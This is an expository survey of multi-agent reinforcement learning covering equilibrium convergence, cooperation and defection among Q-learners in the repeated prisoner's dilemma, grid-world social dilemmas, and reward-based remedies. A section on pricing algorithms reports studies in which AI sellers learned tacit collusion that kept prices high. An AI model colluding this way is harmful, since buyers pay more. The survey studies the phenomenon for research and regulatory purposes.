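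*On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* (Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2026) shows that the impossibility theorem about exact equilibria relies on a game with unusual numerical coincidences and on a demanding definition of convergence. In games without such coincidences, some rules do always converge to a Nash equilibrium. Under the simplest, an agent picks an equilibrium and moves straight towards it, but the agent must first find that equilibrium, and no known algorithm does so efficiently in every game. Biggar and colleagues conjecture that for every rule that always converges, even a single step is too hard to compute. After seven decades of research, nobody has found a rule that is both easy to compute and certain to reach a Nash equilibrium in every game.

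Even the weaker guarantee of a coarse correlated equilibrium is harder to obtain in games with many states. A central computer can find such equilibria efficiently in Markov games, but *Hardness of Independent Learning and Sparse Equilibrium Computation in Markov Games* (2023) presents hardness results for agents that learn independently.

### Poor and unfair equilibria

Independent learners can converge to a bad outcome. The prisoner's dilemma is a potential game, with Φ = 3 − p − q − pq, where p and q are the probabilities of cooperating. Φ is 0 when both agents cooperate and 3 when both defect, so the theorem that rules out cycles also guarantees that policy-gradient learners without memory reach mutual defection. The potential measures each agent's incentive to change, and it can rise while everyone's reward falls. In the climbing game, Φ is the reward itself, so it can't rise while rewards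 fall, but learners can still stop at a local maximum where the reward is 7.

Convergence does not guarantee a fair result either. Chicken, with the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 used earlier, is a potential game too. If the other driver goes straight with probability q, the gradient of a driver's expected payoff with respect to its own probability p of going straight is 2 − 3q. Two drivers trained together from p = 0.50 and q = 0.49 both become more likely to go straight at first, but the gap between them grows in proportion to its size. Once the first driver's probability passes two thirds, the second gains by swerving more often. Because the first driver started 0.01 higher, it ends up always going straight and getting 5, while the second always swerves and gets 1.

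The outcome depends on how the drivers were trained. Two copies that share weights and have no way to tell themselves apart always have p = q. If training credits each copy's actions only with that copy's reward, both settle at two thirds, which is Chicken's third equilibrium, with its frequent crashes. When drivers trained with different partners first meet, each plays the role it learned. If each is equally likely to have learned either role, a quarter of such pairs will crash every time they meet, even though each driver had converged to an equilibrium with its training partner.

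## Defection and tacit cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma

Gradient learners without memory always end in mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma, because a partner without memory can't respond to what they do. Most agents that share an environment meet many times and remember something of earlier rounds. An agent that defects may then lose reward later when its partner responds, so cooperation can be the better choice even for an agent that maximizes only its own reward. Independent learners can learn to cooperate in this setting, but they usually don't.

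### What naive learners usually do

Sandholm and Crites (1996), in *Multiagent reinforcement learning in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, had several kinds of Q-learner play the repeated game. All learned to play optimally against tit-for-tat, a fixed strategy that cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's last move. They had trouble against another Q-learner, because the other's learning kept changing the environment and neither started with a policy for encouraging cooperation. The learners that did best had a longer memory of past rounds, kept their estimates in tables instead of neural networks, and explored for longer.

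In a later and starker result, *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2017) describes 50 runs in which two naive policy-gradient learners trained together in a game that paid −1 each for mutual cooperation and −2 each for mutual defection. Each policy consisted of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the opening round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. The discount factor was 0.96, so future payoffs counted heavily, yet the agents averaged −1.98 a round. The result was the same whether they estimated their gradients from play or were given exact ones, which rules out noisy estimates as the cause. Agents that allowed for the effect of their own behaviour on the other's next update averaged −1.06 with exact gradients, and *AI Finds A Way* (2026) recounts the researchers' surprise that these agents had arrived at tit-for-tat.

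A new policy is close to random, so its next move hardly depends on the last round. Defecting against such a partner earns more reward because it barely affects the partner's later moves, just as with policies that have no memory. Both agents therefore learn to defect after every outcome. Once both do, an agent that cooperates alone only lowers its own reward. Cooperating would earn more against a partner that already answered cooperation with cooperation and defection with defection, but neither agent starts with such a policy.

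### What repetition makes possible

In each round of the prisoner's dilemma, an agent gets T for defecting against a cooperator, R for mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection and S for cooperating against a defector, where T > R > P > S. The simplest deterrent is grim trigger, which cooperates only if both agents cooperated in the last round. An agent facing grim trigger earns R/(1 − γ) by always cooperating, where γ is the discount factor. If the agent defects, it gets T once and P in every later round, for a total of T + γP/(1 − γ). Cooperating is at least as good when γ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P), which is 0.5 when T, R, P and S are 5, 3, 1 and 0.

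Always defecting is also an equilibrium, however patient the agents are. Repetition adds cooperative equilibria without removing this one, and the definition of an equilibrium gives no basis for choosing between them.

A Q-learner that remembers one round faces four states, one for each outcome of that round, and picks one of two actions in each, so it has 2⁴ = 16 deterministic strategies. Usui and Ueda showed in 2021 that only three of the 16 can be an equilibrium when both agents play the same one. The test is stricter than for an ordinary Nash equilibrium because the strategy must be a best reply after every outcome, including outcomes that arise only when an agent explores. The table lists these three strategies and two others discussed below. C stands for cooperating and D for defecting, and each outcome lists the agent's own move first.

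| Strategy | After CC | After CD | After DC | After DD | Equilibrium, without exploration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | D | D | D | D | always |
| Grim trigger | C | D | D | D | if γ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P) |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | C | D | D | C | if γ ≥ (T − R)/(R − P) |
| Tit-for-tat | C | D | C | D | only by numerical coincidence |
| Lose-shift | D | D | D | C | no |

Win-stay, lose-shift cooperates if both agents made the same move in the last round and defects if their moves differed. Suppose both agents follow it and one of them defects once after mutual cooperation. It gets T. The moves differed, so both defect in the next round and get P. Now the moves match, so both go back to cooperating for good. In the two rounds affected, the agent has received T + γP instead of R + γR, so it has no reason to defect if

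T − R ≤ γ(R − P).

The left side is the gain from defecting, and the right side is the loss from one round of punishment. With payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, the condition holds when γ is at least 0.5. With 5, 3, 1 and 0, the gain is 2 and the loss is 2γ, so the condition fails for every γ below 1. In that game, grim trigger is the only cooperative strategy of the three that can be an equilibrium, but one exploratory defection sends both agents into mutual defection. They return to cooperation only if both happen to try cooperating in the same round, whereas win-stay, lose-shift recovers after a single round of punishment.

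Two patient tit-for-tat players that begin by cooperating are in a Nash equilibrium, but tit-for-tat fails the stricter test. After one stray defection, the players take turns defecting on each other. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the prospect of this alternation deters a defection only if γ is at least two thirds. But at any γ above two thirds, the victim would do better to overlook the defection than to punish it.

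### From always defect to win-stay, lose-shift

Q-learners can reach win-stay, lose-shift even if they begin by defecting after every outcome. Bertrand, Duque and colleagues (2025) proved this in *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* for two players that use a single table of estimates, a form of shared weights. The table's starting values must be optimistic, meaning higher than experience will justify.

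An example with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, γ = 0.6 and no exploration shows how the proof works. Mutual defection forever is worth 1/(1 − 0.6) = 2.5, and mutual cooperation forever is worth 7.5. Alternating between the two, starting with defection, is worth 4.375. Suppose both players have just defected. In the table, the values after mutual defection are 4.5 for defecting and 4 for cooperating, and the values after mutual cooperation are 5.5 for defecting and 5 for cooperating.

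Both players keep defecting, and only their estimate for defecting after mutual defection changes, falling from 4.5 towards 2.5. Once it drops below 4, cooperating has the higher estimate, although neither player has tried it, and both switch. They now follow the lose-shift strategy, cooperating after mutual defection but still defecting after mutual cooperation, so they alternate between the two.

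While the players alternate, the estimate for defecting after mutual cooperation falls from 5.5 towards 4.375. Once it drops below 5, they start cooperating after mutual cooperation too. From then on they cooperate in every round, and the estimate for doing so rises towards 7.5. They would still defect after a round in which their moves differed, because their estimates for that case have not changed. They have therefore reached the strategy win-stay, lose-shift.

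In this example, the starting value for cooperating after mutual defection has to lie between 2.5 and 4.375, and the one for cooperating after mutual cooperation between 4.375 and 7.5. In simulations where a starting value broke one of the proof's conditions, the players did not reach win-stay, lose-shift. Bertrand and colleagues also proved that players who explore reach either lose-shift or win-stay, lose-shift with high probability if the exploration and learning rates are small enough. In their simulations, cooperation disappeared when the exploration rate was 0.2. A neural network that trained first against a random opponent and then against itself also went from always defecting to win-stay, lose-shift, after about 6,000 updates.

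This result depends heavily on the self-play assumption. Two players that use the same table and start from mutual defection make the same move in every round unless one of them explores. Without exploration, neither ever receives S or T, the temptation payoff that makes the game a dilemma, so neither payoff appears in the conditions on the starting values. Exploration brings the temptation back, but the simulations used a mild dilemma, in which win-stay, lose-shift is an equilibrium for any γ above 0.125.

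Bertrand and colleagues call self-play the major limitation of their analysis. They cite simulations by Barfuss and Meylahn (2023) in which learners that did not share a table kept switching strategies but played win-stay, lose-shift most of the time.

### Learners with separate tables

Separate learners often do worse than that. Kasberger, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Cooperation*, trained pairs of Q-learners together, each with its own table, until neither had changed its strategy for 100 million rounds or the run reached a billion rounds. They used T = 50, P = 25 and S = 12, set R at 32, 40 or 48, and ran 1,000 pairs for every combination of settings. Under the standard learning settings, the average rate of cooperation did not exceed 60 percent in any game. People playing the same twelve games in laboratories cooperated more in every one, though the difference was not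 always statistically significant.

The existence of a cooperative equilibrium poorly predicted whether the learners would cooperate. With R = 40, win-stay, lose-shift is an equilibrium from γ = 2/3 upwards, yet at γ = 0.75 the learners cooperated in only 0.35 percent of rounds, compared with about 60 percent for people. More exploration did not reliably increase cooperation. It raised the learners' cooperation rate slightly above people's when γ was 0.95 and R was at least 40, but cut it from about 40 to about 20 percent when γ was 0.9 and R was 40.

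In the games most favourable to cooperation, with R = 48 and γ of 0.9 or more, the most common strategy was lose-shift. In Bertrand and colleagues' proof, players pass through this stage, but many of Kasberger and colleagues' pairs stayed at it, cooperating in every other round. Lose-shift is never an equilibrium, because an agent that knows its partner will cooperate after mutual defection could defect and collect 50. The learners did not discover this because their exploration faded out while their estimate of the value of defecting was still out of date. When Kasberger and colleagues kept exploration at 5 percent or more, lose-shift became rarer. It vanished only when the learners changed partners within larger groups during training, and grim trigger then became the main cooperative strategy. The form of cooperation therefore depends on how many partners a learner has had, as well as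 on the game.

### When exploration never stops

Most studies of this kind let exploration fade out so that the strategies eventually stop changing. A program used in a changing market would probably have to keep exploring, so Meylahn and Schäfer (2026), in *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners*, trained pairs of learners together with constant rates of learning and exploration. Such learners never settle on one strategy, so Meylahn and Schäfer measured the share of time the learners spent in each.

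They predict the result from how easily each equilibrium comes undone. A learner abandons a strategy when chance events reverse the order of its two estimates in some state, which is more likely if the estimates are close together. Leaving exploration aside, an agent loses P − S by cooperating once when both always defect. When both play win-stay, lose-shift, it loses γ(R − P) − (T − R) by defecting once after mutual cooperation. Cooperation should take up most of the time if departing from it is the costlier mistake:

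γ(R − P) − (T − R) > P − S.

This requires much more than an equilibrium. With payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0 and γ = 0.6, win-stay, lose-shift is an equilibrium, but its margin is only 0.2, compared with 1 for always defecting. No γ below 1 gives win-stay, lose-shift the larger margin. Raising R from 3 to 3.5 lowers the threshold for this to γ = 0.6. Exploration raises the threshold again, to about 0.77 by Meylahn and Schäfer's full formula if each agent picks a random action in a tenth of rounds.

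Meylahn and Schäfer tested the formula on 13,680 combinations of payoffs and learning settings, running each one ten times for 200 million rounds. Cooperative strategies dominated in part of this range, and the formula predicted where they would, with macro F1 scores of 0.85 to 0.95. Macro F1 combines false alarms and misses for both outcomes. A perfect predictor scores 1, and one that always predicts the same outcome scores at most 0.5.

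The scores depend on what counts as cooperation. The formula scored about 0.95 at predicting whether the agents would spend more than half their time in mutual defection, but only 0.6 to 0.7 at predicting whether they would spend at least half of it in mutual cooperation. Near the threshold, the agents spent much of their time in rounds where one cooperated and the other defected, taking each role about equally often, so the formula is better at predicting where mutual defection stops being dominant than where mutual cooperation becomes dominant. It also scored lower, at about 0.82, when the learning and exploration rates were both 0.025, because 200 million rounds were then often too few for the effect of the starting values to wear off.

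### Pricing algorithms

Two competing sellers face much the same situation as players in a prisoner's dilemma. Both earn more if both charge high prices, but each can gain by undercutting the other. If they keep prices high without agreeing to, economists call this tacit collusion, and buyers pay more as a result. Antitrust law generally requires an agreement, as *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) points out, so it is unclear how the law would apply to programs that learned to collude by themselves.

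The best-known evidence that independently trained agents can learn to cooperate tacitly is a 2020 paper by Emilio Calvano and colleagues, *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*. According to Kasberger and colleagues, the Q-learners in this and a related study often settled on collusive prices. If one seller cut its price, average prices fell and then gradually rose again, which looks like punishment followed by forgiveness.

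Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn (2022), in *Robust Algorithmic Collusion*, used the same kind of market and put figures on the effect. Two sellers each choose from 20 prices and remember the prices of the last round. If both have a marginal cost of 1, the equilibrium price for a single round is about 1.47 and the price that maximises their joint profit is about 1.92. A collusion index measures how far profits have moved from the competitive level towards the joint maximum:

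M = (average profit − competitive profit)/(maximum joint profit − competitive profit).

Sellers that trained together reached an average index of 0.70 to 0.87, depending on their costs. When Eschenbaum and colleagues forced one seller to cut its price, the other cut its price too, and both gradually returned to the high price. *Beyond Human Intervention* (2025) reports a similar response, averaged over 80 runs. In *By Fair Means or Foul* (2024), neural-network sellers trained with PPO or deep Q-learning also charged more than the competitive price without being told to, even with only a limited view of their competitors' prices.

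Critics doubt that this is collusion in the usual sense. Meylahn and Schäfer summarise papers by Abada and Lambin (2023) and Lambin (2024), which attribute much of the effect to fading exploration and argue that the apparent punishments may be by-products of learning. A seller that stops exploring too early may keep its price high only because it underestimates the profit from undercutting. The lose-shift players described above show that this can happen, since they kept using a strategy that any well-informed agent would abandon. Kasberger and colleagues cite a finding by Asker and colleagues (2024) that prices quickly fall to the competitive level if the algorithm also updates its estimates for prices it didn't choose. Similarly, no-regret learners that see what every action would have earned rarely cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma.

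Meylahn and Schäfer's result is a partial answer to the criticism, because their learners never stopped exploring and some still cooperated most of the time. But they did so only where the payoffs were favourable, and the game had two actions instead of a range of prices. Fading exploration probably explains some of the collusion in simulations, though it can't explain all of it.

### Sellers that trained apart

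In all of these pricing experiments the sellers trained with each other, whereas rival firms would normally train their programs separately. Eschenbaum and colleagues trained 250 pairs at each of eight cost levels, then froze the policies and matched sellers from different runs that had used the same market and algorithm but different random numbers. Profits fell to the competitive level on average, and further rounds of play did not restore collusion. When the new rival also had different costs from the training partner, the index fell by 72 percent on average, and the seller with the lower costs kept most of what remained.

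Each seller had learned a strategy that suited only its training partner. A seller with 20 prices and one round of memory has 400 states and therefore 20⁴⁰⁰ possible strategies, compared with 16 for a prisoner's dilemma player with the same memory. Pairs that had settled on the same high price often punished a price cut in different ways. When Eschenbaum and colleagues combined one seller from each of two such pairs, play could end in several outcomes, none of which was the high price both had charged in training.

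If the sellers kept updating their estimates after meeting, they eventually restored a fairly high level of collusion, even without exploring, but this took a long time. The original training had needed over two million rounds on average, or more than two centuries at one price change an hour. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) reports that Fish and colleagues also name long training as a practical barrier for Q-learners, and say that pricing agents built on language models avoid it.

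The high prices were more robust in a simpler design, in which each seller could see only its own last price. The collusion index was then almost the same with a stranger as with the training partner, although it was high only at the higher cost levels. Eschenbaum and colleagues conclude that regulators should watch for firms coordinating on the design of their algorithms, since each firm could then train its program alone and still end up with high prices. But a seller that can't see its rival's price can't punish a price cut, so the high prices last only as long as neither firm looks for a more profitable price. Continued learning lowered the sellers' profits in this version.

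### Evidence from petrol stations

The most direct field evidence comes from German petrol stations. *Who Leads and Who Collects* reports that Assad and colleagues (2024) compared local markets with two competitors and found that margins rose after both had adopted pricing software, but not when only one had. Hammond and colleagues' figure for the rise in duopoly margins also concerns German petrol stations.

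This pattern fits collusion better than the more innocent explanations. If the software merely predicted demand better, a station should have gained from adopting it alone. Faster pricing could also raise margins, because Brown and MacKay (2023) found that prices rise for all sellers when some adopt faster pricing technology than others. But that effect should appear when only one of two stations has the software, and German margins did not rise in that case.

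It is harder to say how the stations' programs came to cooperate. If they had trained separately and then stopped learning, Eschenbaum and colleagues' results suggest that prices would have been competitive. The programs may have kept learning against each other in the market, perhaps with faster methods than the Q-learning used in the simulations. Rival stations may also have bought their software from the same supplier, which would make the programs less independent than their owners. These explanations call for different remedies, but margins alone aren't enough to distinguish them.

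## Overuse and free riding in simulated worlds

Sellers in a pricing simulation cooperate by choosing a single action, a high price. Cooperating in a shared fishery is much harder, because a crew has to find the fish, judge how many are left, watch other crews and hold back day after day. It may fail through lack of skill even when holding back would be in its interest. To study this kind of cooperation, researchers moved from payoff tables to grid worlds, small simulated maps in which agents walk about, gather food and get in one another's way. Independent learners in these worlds often exhaust a shared resource or leave its upkeep to others. Many proposed remedies change the agents' rewards, which is easy if one developer controls every agent and much harder if the agents belong to rivals.

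### Cooperation as a course of behaviour

In a payoff table, cooperation is a single move, and both agents choose their moves at the same time. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, pointed out that in real dilemmas cooperativeness is a property of a whole policy and varies by degree. An agent can also get some idea of what the other is starting to do, though it sees only part of the world.

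Their alternative, the sequential social dilemma, is a Markov game together with two separate sets of policies, one that counts as cooperating and one that counts as defecting. Researchers sort policies by some measure of behaviour, such as how often an agent attacks, with a threshold for each set. Policies between the thresholds belong to neither. Pairs of policies then play whole episodes, and their average rewards fill in a two-by-two table. R, P, S and T mean the same as in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, but each is now the reward from a long stretch of play. The game is a sequential social dilemma if, from at least one starting state, the table satisfies four conditions:

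- R > P: mutual cooperation beats mutual defection.
- R > S: mutual cooperation beats being the only cooperator.
- 2R > T + S: mutual cooperation beats an equal chance of exploiting and being the victim.
- T > R or P > S, or both.

Greed is the temptation to exploit a cooperator (T > R), and fear is the wish to avoid cooperating with a defector (P > S). The prisoner's dilemma has both motives, Chicken has only greed, and the stag hunt has only fear. The Chicken payoffs used earlier fail the third condition, 2R > T + S, because both sides equal 6. Leibo and colleagues' version meets it by using T = 4 instead of 5.

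For larger groups, Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, compared the rewards an agent would earn by cooperating and by defecting, for each possible number of cooperators among the others. A Schelling diagram plots these rewards as two curves. Greed means that defecting earns a higher reward when many others cooperate, and fear means that it does so when few cooperate. Designers now use these diagrams to check new worlds, including the nine in the test suite *SocialJax* (2025).

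### Gathering and Wolfpack

In Gathering, two agents collect apples for a reward of 1 each, and every apple grows back after a fixed delay. An agent can fire a beam straight ahead, and a rival hit twice disappears from the map for a set time. Removing the rival earns nothing directly, but it leaves the remaining agent alone with the apples. Leibo and colleagues measured aggression by how often an agent fired while both were on the map.

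In Wolfpack, two wolves chase a prey animal. When one catches it, every wolf within a certain radius receives a reward, and the reward is larger if both are within that radius. Joint hunting counts as cooperating and lone hunting as defecting.

The two agents trained together, each using Q-learning with its own neural network (a deep Q-network). In Gathering, Leibo and colleagues varied how fast the apples grew back and how long a tagged agent stayed away. After 40 million steps, agents were highly aggressive where apples were scarce or removal lasted long, and less so where apples were plentiful or removal was short. The differences appeared early, and any later changes in an agent's aggression were almost always increases. In Wolfpack, a larger bonus for joint captures or a wider radius led to more joint hunting. Some wolves met first and then hunted together, while others found the prey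 and waited for their partner.

Leibo and colleagues filled in the payoff table for Gathering by taking peaceful policies from the rich settings and aggressive ones from the harsh settings and having them play each other. Most of the settings that met the four conditions were prisoner's dilemmas. Two aggressive agents take turns removing each other, so each gets some time alone with the apples, whereas a peaceful agent facing an aggressive one gets none. Wolfpack produced prisoner's dilemmas, stag hunts and games of Chicken.

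Games with the same kind of payoff table can respond differently to a change in the learners. Larger networks made agents more aggressive in Gathering but made wolves hunt together more often. Leibo and colleagues attribute this to which behaviour is harder to learn. Hitting a moving rival takes more skill than picking apples, and hunting together takes more skill than hunting alone. On this account, larger networks help agents learn the harder behaviour, whether or not it is cooperative. The default networks had only two layers of 32 units, so the experiment supports this mechanism better than it supports any forecast about large models.

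In both grid worlds, more patient agents (those with a higher discount factor γ) defected more readily, whereas in the repeated prisoner's dilemma a high γ allows cooperation to be an equilibrium. In Gathering, this is probably because tagging takes time now and brings apples later, so a patient learner values it more.

### Harvest and the tragedy of the commons

In Harvest, also called the commons game, agents gather apples from a supply that they can destroy. Apples grow back faster when other apples remain nearby. In the version from *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017), a missing apple returns with probability 0.1 per step if more than four apples remain within two squares, 0.01 if one or two remain, and 0 if none do. A patch stripped of all its apples therefore stays bare until the episode ends. Agents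 can also tag each other with a beam that removes the target for 25 steps.

Because one agent's reward says little about the group, Perolat and colleagues tracked four measures. Efficiency is the total reward per step. Sustainability is the average time at which agents collect rewards, so steady harvesting through a 1,000-step episode scores about 500, and stripping the map at a steady rate by the halfway point scores about 250. Peace is the average number of agents that are not in time-out. Equality is one minus the Gini coefficient,

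E = 1 − Σ_i Σ_j |R_i − R_j| / (2N Σ_i R_i),

where R_i is agent i's total reward and N the number of agents. It equals 1 if all collect the same amount and 1/N if one agent takes everything.

Twelve deep Q-learners, trained together, went through three phases. At first they moved at random and collected many apples because the stock stayed healthy. They then became efficient pickers, and from about episode 900 they stripped the map, at worst collecting less than half as many apples as when they had acted at random. After about episode 1,500 the harvest recovered and rose slightly above its original level. The agents had learned to tag each other with a beam rather than to restrain their picking. They did this first when apples were scarce and later even when they were not, so fewer agents were picking at any time. Without the beam, the final policies were much less sustainable. *Gossip Agents*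 (2026) describes the same outcome as sustainability through exclusion.

An agent alone on a map learned a policy close to the best sustainable one, so the difficulty came from sharing the map. When Perolat and colleagues gave the beam to only one of the twelve agents, that agent drove the others out of one area and harvested it sustainably, while the rest exhausted most of the map. On maps with walled regions where every agent could tag, an agent that learned early to guard an entrance could take most of the apples for a long time. Tagging was also a dilemma, because late in training an agent earned more by tagging no matter how many others did, but the group's total was highest when seven of the twelve did not tag.

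More recent learners fail in similar ways. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, trained separate PPO agents together in the version of Harvest from Melting Pot, a suite of multi-agent tests, and added players one at a time. Groups of two to four kept the apples growing, but the harvest collapsed with five to seven. An agent keeps the whole apple it picks, while slower regrowth affects everyone, so its own share of the loss shrinks as the group grows. In *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026), independent actor-critic learners collected the most early in training and later left hardly any apples on the map. Their equality was still high, so a fairness measure alone would not have revealed the collapse.

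### Cleanup and free riding

In Cleanup, agents cooperate by working rather than by holding back, as they do in Harvest. Apples grow in a field only if the river that waters it is clean enough. Waste builds up continually, and each episode starts with too much for any apples to grow, so no agent earns anything if none of them cleans the river. An agent earns nothing while cleaning, and the new apples go to whoever is in the field.

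Hughes and colleagues trained groups of five selfish agents with A3C, a policy-gradient method closely related to A2C, and the groups failed to reach good outcomes in either Cleanup or Harvest. One possible explanation is that the reward for cleaning comes late, so agents may never discover its value. Willis and colleagues reduced this problem by starting their seven agents from a policy that already knew how to clean and harvest. In one recorded run, three agents cleaned at the start, left for the field as soon as apples appeared, and returned to cleaning only when pollution had completely stopped apple growth. *OpenSocialJax* (2026) reports that language models tested in a similar world also cleaned at first and then increasingly left the work to others.

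### Failure without temptation

Agents can earn low rewards even when they have no temptation to defect. In a stag hunt, for example, an agent gains nothing by defecting on a partner who cooperates. Yasir, Howes and colleagues (2024) built a stag hunt on a 5-by-5 grid in *Environment Complexity and Nash Equilibria in a Sequential Social Dilemma*. Two agents earn 25 each if they reach the stag's square together, an agent earns 2 for reaching a plant, and an agent that hunts the stag alone loses 1. The episode ends once both agents have received a reward.

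Yasir and colleagues made eight variants, which differed in whether the agents started in fixed or random places, whether the stag did, and whether the stag moved towards the nearest agent or wandered at random. They trained separate PPO learners together, with five runs per variant. In five variants, the agents hunted the stag together much of the time. In the other three, all with a wandering stag, they almost always gathered plants instead, for a combined reward of about 4 rather than 50. Training for 12,000 iterations instead of 1,000 and searching for better settings did not help.

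Yasir and colleagues used a training curriculum that removed the reward for plants during the first half of training and then restored it. Pairs trained this way kept hunting after it was restored and averaged 8 to 15 points each, compared with just under 2 for foraging pairs. The agents could therefore sustain a better outcome once they had found it.

Yasir and colleagues interpret mutual foraging as the safe equilibrium of the stag hunt, which complexity makes more attractive. But fear of hunting alone doesn't fully explain the foraging, given the payoffs. If the other agent hunts with probability p, hunting in the one-shot table earns 26p − 1, which exceeds the 2 from foraging whenever p is above about 12 percent. Even with the rewards that trained policies earned in the most random variant, the threshold is only about 19 percent. A single PPO controller that moved both agents and maximised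 their combined reward also failed in the same three variants, though it had no partner to distrust. Much of the problem was probably that two agents rarely land on a wandering stag at the same time by chance, so they get little experience of the larger reward.

Willis and colleagues found another false dilemma in a five-agent world called Externality Mushrooms. A red mushroom gives a reward of 1 to the agent that eats it, a green one gives a reward of 2 split among everyone, and eating either kind makes more of that kind grow. Eating green is better even for a selfish agent, because the others later eat the extra green mushrooms and share the reward. PPO learners that began in the full group ate almost only red mushrooms and did poorly. Those that first trained in smaller groups, where an agent's own share of a green mushroom is larger, learned to eat green. Changing whose welfare the agents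 were trained to promote did not help here, because they had not learned what was good for themselves.

### Fairness as part of the reward

Where the dilemma is real, one remedy is to give agents a dislike of unequal outcomes. Hughes and colleagues adapted a model from behavioural economics in which agent i learns from

u_i = r_i − [α/(N − 1)] Σ_{j≠i} max(r_j − r_i, 0) − [β/(N − 1)] Σ_{j≠i} max(r_i − r_j, 0).

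The α term penalizes an agent for earning less than others, roughly envy, and the β term penalizes it for earning more, roughly guilt. Because agents pick apples at different moments, the penalties are based on running totals in which older rewards gradually fade.

In Cleanup, two agents in groups of five guilty agents regularly cleaned large amounts of waste, and the group's reward rose. Envy did not help in Cleanup, but it did in Harvest, where an agent could give up 1 unit of reward to fine another agent 50. One envious agent among five was enough to make the harvest sustainable, although the fines consumed a very large part of the gains. The guilt and envy penalties both helped by giving agents an immediate reason to avoid behaviour whose harm would come later. When Hughes and colleagues delayed these penalties, the benefit disappeared.

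An owner competing with others would have little reason to build guilt into its agent. Hughes and colleagues describe their guilty agents as "quite exploitable" and found that most of the group had to share the trait for it to work. A guilty agent among selfish ones would clean the river while they ate. A lone envious agent can change the others' behaviour, but its owner bears the loss from issuing fines while everyone shares the benefit. Both traits also require agents to see each other's rewards, which rival firms normally keep private. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (2026) tests agents that use estimates instead.

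The penalties also depend on the scale of the rewards. Altmann, Phan and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards*, used Hughes and colleagues' preferred values, α = 5 and β = 0.05, in a prisoner's dilemma that paid the exploiter 0 and the victim −3. Guilt lowered the exploiter's payoff only to −0.15, still far better than the −1 for mutual cooperation, and the agents did not learn to cooperate.

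### Sharing rewards

Agents can instead exchange part of what they earn. In Willis and colleagues' scheme, each of n agents keeps a share s of its reward and divides the rest equally among the others:

R_i′ = sR_i + [(1 − s)/(n − 1)] Σ_{j≠i} R_j.

At s = 1 the agents are fully selfish, and at s = 1/n every agent receives the group's average. The self-interest level is the largest s at which cooperating is still better for every agent whatever the others do. Willis and colleagues estimated it by starting from selfish policies, lowering s in stages and looking for the point where total reward was no longer significantly below the best they had measured.

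For seven agents, the estimate was between 0.29 and 0.33 in Harvest and between 0.25 and 0.29 in Cleanup, so agents had to give away around 70 percent of their rewards. In Harvest, the average total reward jumped from 295 at s = 0.33 to 540 at s = 0.29. In Cleanup, one agent cleaned full-time, picked no apples, and relied on its share of the other agents' rewards. The estimates depend partly on the learning method, since agents that had previously trained alone, and had never settled into selfish habits with others, learned to cooperate at a somewhat higher s. Even with sharing, the seven agents in Harvest collected less than one agent on its own.

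The scheme requires every agent to commit in advance, so rivals would need an enforceable contract that covered all of them. Willis and colleagues suggest that fishing nations could exchange part of their profits, but each nation might prefer to stay out while the others joined. In their Harvest tests, an agent always earned more with a selfish policy, however many others showed restraint. A lone adopter at s = 0.29 would give away 71 percent of its income and receive nothing back. It would also have no reason to conserve apples, because the income it kept would still depend only on its own harvest.

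Altmann and colleagues' method, DRIVE, adjusts the transfers to the situation. An agent whose last step went at least as well as expected reports its reward to its neighbours. A neighbour replies with its own average reward minus the reported reward, and both agents adjust the rewards they learn from by that difference. If one agent keeps exploiting another in the prisoner's dilemma, the difference is S − T. The exploiter then learns from T + (S − T) = S and the victim from T. Swapping these two payoffs makes cooperating always better, because R > S and T > P.

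DRIVE kept agents cooperating when Altmann and colleagues rescaled the rewards during training, because its transfers grow and shrink with the payoffs. They tested it in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a coin-collecting game and a 12-agent Harvest. Methods with fixed payments often failed to sustain cooperation under the same changes.

DRIVE depends on honest reports, though. A false reply can penalise an agent that did nothing wrong, and if no agents take part, they are ordinary selfish learners again. An adopter that cooperates still gets S against a rival that exploits it and ignores the exchange. If the exchange changes only the rewards agents learn from, the exploiter's owner still collects T and has a financial reason to train without the exchange.

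### Learned incentives and punishment

The right incentives are often hard to write by hand, so Chacon-Chamorro, Giraldo and Quijano inferred them from examples (*Learning Incentive Structures for Cooperative Resilience in Multi-Agent Systems under Social Dilemmas*, 2026). They recorded 500 episodes of two agents acting at random in a small version of Harvest, and removed some apples halfway through each episode. They ranked the episodes by how well the group coped, based on consumption, remaining apples, inequality and the time between meals. An algorithm then found a reward function that gave higher-ranked episodes a higher total reward, and both agents trained on it in addition to their own reward for eating.

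In later tests with new disruptions, these agents ate the last apple in 13.2 percent of episodes, far less often than ordinary PPO agents, and also ate more in total. In a larger world with four agents, the last apple was eaten in 6 of 50 episodes, compared with 25 for ordinary PPO. The best version relied on hand-picked features, such as each agent's distance from the nearest apple, and assumed that every agent could see the whole map. It also gave every agent the same additional reward. One developer or a regulator could arrange that, but Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues did not test a group in which only some agents received the reward. Willis and colleagues' results for Harvest suggest that selfish agents in such a group would take much of what the others left.

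Punishment looks better suited to rivals, because an agent can punish without the target's consent. In *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games*, Tang, Kong and colleagues (2026) gave each agent a network that learns which actions by others would most reduce its reward. The agent penalizes those actions in proportion to the harm, giving up some of its own reward to do so, and punishes less often if this does not make the actions less frequent.

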